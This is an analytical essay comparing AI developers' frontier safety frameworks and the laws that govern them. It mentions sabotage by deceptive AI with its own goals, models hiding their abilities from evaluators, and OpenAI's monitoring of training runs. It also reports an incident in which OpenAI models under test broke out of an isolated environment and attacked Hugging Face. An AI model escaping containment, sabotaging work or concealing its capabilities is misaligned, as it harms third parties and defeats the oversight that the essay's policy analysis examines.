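Version 2.2 kept this structure. A threshold determined when Anthropic had to upgrade its protections, and the matching "Required Safeguards" determined what standard they had to meet. Every model had to meet at least the ASL-2 standards for deployment and security. When a model reached the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, both standards rose to ASL-3. Anthropic intended the Required Safeguards to reduce risk to an acceptable level, so it had judged what was acceptable when it wrote the policy, before it knew which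 models the safeguards would apply to.

The deployment standard also depended on who had access to the system. From version 2.0 of its policy on, Anthropic required a system open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, it required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead.

To stay at the lower standards, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds, using elicitation that matched what attackers could be expected to do. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities was low.

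Version 2.2 changed only how the policy treated theft by employees. The previous version had excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold concerned many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to this risk.

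This argument doesn't cover the case where an employee publishes the weights. Critics could also suspect that Anthropic had adjusted the standard to fit what it was ready to deliver, because it made the change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

### Risk Reports under version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. The policy now lists four thresholds, with two sets of measures for each. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow that set on its own.

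Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay development only in certain cases, for instance when it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may choose to pause in other cases.

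Critics object that reaching a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to do much. Anthropic's reply is more convincing about pausing than about securing model weights. A rival may replace a product that Anthropic withholds, but a rival's poor security doesn't make the theft of Anthropic's weights harmless unless the rival's model is about as capable.

The two columns, Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans, differ most on models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, which should stop routine operations by leading state agencies. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Under version 2.2, it had expected to need ASL-4 security at the comparable threshold. Williams and Freund list the ASL-3 protections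 among the measures that Anthropic still commits to unilaterally, so the minimum protection the current policy guarantees for these models is weaker than what Anthropic thinks they need.

Anthropic's policy no longer includes fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels, which Anthropic found too rigid. Anthropic now makes its main assessment in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the models' capabilities and its safeguards, then estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

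A Risk Report can correct errors that a threshold on the model leaves in place, because it can take account of who has access and which filters are running. The report must also discuss noteworthy cases in which the safeguards departed from the previous description, even temporarily. This rule is meant to reveal cases like the contractor traffic that ran without filters for eleven months, but a company can only report departures it has noticed.

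Version 3.4 gives no figure for how much residual risk is too much. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report's risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide whether one is adequate. But it must bring in outside reviewers only if a report covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review.

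Version 3.4 also doesn't require evaluators to test a helpful-only model. Anthropic has to document its capability tests and make a significant effort to find evidence of risk, but it chooses which version of the model to test. The policy doesn't cover open release, since Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models.

### Thresholds that depend on use or on the pace of progress

Two of the four thresholds can't be determined from a model's test scores. One concerns sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own. A system reaches it only if it has some capacity for independent action and deception, and people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be over this threshold at an AI company where it helps train its successor, and under it when it handles customer service for a shop. Anthropic accordingly labels the column "Capability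 or usage threshold".

The other threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve such automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the usual rate. In its example, developers would normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, through more hardware and better methods. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one year, multiplying effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9).

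That makes the threshold hard to apply before a release, because the evidence may only appear in the pace of the whole field. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, it decided that the condition isn't met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

### The new wording on novel weapons

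In May 2026, Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, the threshold had been AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

The new threshold depends on whether AI can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model reaches the threshold if, with its help, the team could design, test, produce and spread an agent that it could create with the best AI models of 2023 only by recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage must also be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

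Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs, but the team still fails without the specialist. That is significant help, so the model could have reached the threshold under the old wording if the weapon were destructive enough, but it doesn't under the new wording. Conversely, a model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 now reaches the threshold, whereas the old wording required a far more harmful weapon.

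Anthropic's only stated reason was that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording describes a clearer experiment. Evaluators could compare a competent team that has the model with a similar team that has a leading specialist, though such specialists are few and may not want to spend months on it. The fixed 2023 comparison also prevents the threshold from rising with each new model.

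The change came three months after Anthropic had said it could hardly rule out the earlier threshold for state weapons programmes, and full substitution is easier to rule out than significant help. This gives some reason to suspect that the new definition was chosen for convenience. However, Anthropic has less to gain from a convenient definition than it did under version 2.2, because its own plan no longer includes state-proof security if the threshold is reached.

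### OpenAI and the Critical designation

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that a system at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

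OpenAI's framework separates the two kinds of evidence more clearly than any other company's. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. Testers should approximate everything the expected adversary could get out of the model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools. A Safeguards Report covers whether the protections are enough for the planned release. If OpenAI changes how people can access a model, for example by enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, it must reassess the model wherever the old reports no longer apply.

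On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a high-level goal.

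A model capability threshold can give early warning. In Astra's case, OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof. It strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

The formal designation followed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. On this set, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

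OpenAI charted scores from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, the configuration for vetted defenders. The framework calls for a version without refusals, which this isn't, so the scores are only a minimum for the model's capability, but that minimum was enough for the designation.

OpenAI judged the safeguards separately and found them sufficient for a restricted release. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security.

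Two parts of this decision are hard to check from outside. First, the 2025 framework doesn't set a detailed standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one. OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before the designation, under new requirements that it had described in blog posts but never added to the framework. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had raised its standards, but they had no earlier text to compare the new requirements with.

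The other concerns theft. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI names two pathways to severe harm that its safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. The protections it describes against malicious use are refusals, classifiers and monitoring, most of which would not apply to a stolen copy of the model. The August post mentions stronger protection for the weights but does not specify which attackers it should stop. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, but naming a class of attacker, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, would reveal little and would let readers compare the security with the danger.

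Some critics object to a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI replies that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions address part of the objection, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

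### The revision that OpenAI promised

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. The need had become clear in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI's monitoring hadn't covered every internal run in which a model used tools.

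OpenAI's monitoring system now covers all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as every use of Astra with tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

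No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The nearest thing to a revision is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards before each move to the next stage, and judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

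That is close to the argument from access routes, with employees treated as a separate route. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Later it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the product. But the post describes current practice, which a company can change more easily than a formally adopted policy.

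OpenAI's second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. Manipulation isn't among the Preparedness Framework's three categories, so a reader needs both documents to know what the company has committed to.

A proposal for the whole industry followed around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They favour defining the limits with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the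 model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better.

A developer can compute perplexity early and for any language model, but it is an even less direct measure of actual danger than a capability threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. They would also miss the gains from better tools. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one can take over a browser. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from the company's internal code, which outsiders can't check. The proposal also leaves open how it would be enforced.

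### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The thresholds therefore apply to the model itself. Google runs early-warning tests, with tools added to the model, and sets an alert level below the threshold to leave time for a response. If a model reaches a threshold, Google must write a safety case for the release and have it approved internally. It must do the same for large-scale internal use if the threshold concerns AI research.

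Google sets separate recommendations for securing model weights. It recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Level 2 is low for the weapons threshold, since it should stop only professional hackers looking for easy targets. Google describes the levels as recommendations to the field, and argues that tight security at one company achieves less if the others don't follow. That is true when any leading model poses the danger, but much less so for a company whose model is ahead of the others.

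Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had to cover open releases because Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models. It started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the steps that would lead to them. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the risk in the proposed deployment, Meta would stop developing it. If a model gave significant help toward such an outcome without uniquely enabling it, Meta would keep the model internal, with access limited to a core team, and could release it after reducing the risk to a moderate level.

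Meta's rating therefore depended on how people would access the model, which suits a decision about release. But good filters could lower a hosted model's rating to moderate, which would remove the policy's reason to guard the weights. The word "uniquely" is also a problem, because a model no longer uniquely enables an outcome once a rival model can do the same. Meta defended open release by arguing that it brings wide benefits and lets outsiders test and improve the models. Those benefits may justify accepting some risk, but they don't show how large the risk is.

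xAI's numerical limit of December 2025 applied with safeguards on, so blocked answers helped the company meet it. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the limit with a broader judgement about residual risk, which also takes safeguards into account, so neither standard shows what the model can do without them.

xAI's framework did address theft. In 2025 the company stated that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state thief from taking its models. But its acceptance criterion couldn't show whether that was the right class of thief to plan for. The same gap matters for open release, since xAI has published the weights of older Grok models. A separate estimate of what each unprotected model can do would answer both questions.

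| Policy | What the threshold covers | Version tested for it | Test of the safeguards | Weight security | Open release and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | The model's ability | Elicitation to match attackers | A set standard, ASL-2 or ASL-3, varying with the type of user | Rises with the threshold | Internal use needs access controls and monitoring |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Ability, and in one case how people use the system | Anthropic's choice | Residual risk across models, in Risk Reports | At least ASL-3 for weapons; more only recommended | No rule on open release; reports cover the riskiest internal models |
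| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model's ability | A version with almost no refusals | Sufficient reduction of severe risk for each release | Stronger at High and Critical | Releasing weights can require new reports; Critical models need safeguards in development |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model's ability without safeguards | The model with added tools | A safety case for each release | Recommended RAND level 2, 3 or 4 | Safety case for large internal use at the AI research thresholds |
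| Meta (February 2025) | Risk in the proposed deployment | The model, judged against attack scenarios | Part of the threshold | Strict limits on access if risk stays high | Open release if risk is moderate |
| xAI (December 2025, June 2026) | What the safeguarded system does, later residual risk | The system with safeguards on | Part of the acceptance test | Aimed at non-state thieves | No estimate for the unprotected model |

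### What the EU code adds

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. They can show that they do this by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show this by other means.

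The chapter has rules for both kinds of measurement. Signatories define risk tiers mainly by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. When they test the model, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power where these help. They must match the effort of people who might realistically misuse the model, and guard against the model hiding its ability. These requirements go beyond what most of the companies commit to in their own policies, and signatories can't treat a model's refusal to do a task as evidence that it is unable to do it.

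Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The developer of a hosted product can meet this standard with filters, but a developer that publishes the weights has to show that the safeguards built into them survive further training. Refusal training alone would probably not meet that standard for a highly capable model, based on the evidence from gpt-oss and GLM-5.3.

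The code also requires signatories to have independent experts test the model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. After release, they must give a suitable number of researchers free access to the most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. An evaluator with access to both could compare them on the same tasks, which hardly any outsider has been able to do.

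A signatory has to set a security goal for the model's weights that names the thieves it wants to stop, including outside groups and insiders, based on the model's current and expected abilities. The duty lasts until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk to theft, and it makes sense when the open model is better at everything that matters. Relying on a general ranking would be a mistake, because a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in biology.

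### California's SB 53

Under Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are enough, secures unreleased model weights and handles risks from internal use. The law lets the company decide what these policies contain. A developer may set a threshold on the model alone or on the system with its filters, but it must follow the threshold it publishes. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

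Vague wording gives the developer an advantage. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep residual risk acceptable than a promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by specifying which version of a model a company must test, as the EU code does.

California's first big case over a frontier developer's safeguards relies on other laws. In November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has worked openly to fix the problem. The attack came from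 models inside OpenAI's own test environment, so the case doesn't depend on whether the filters on its public products worked.
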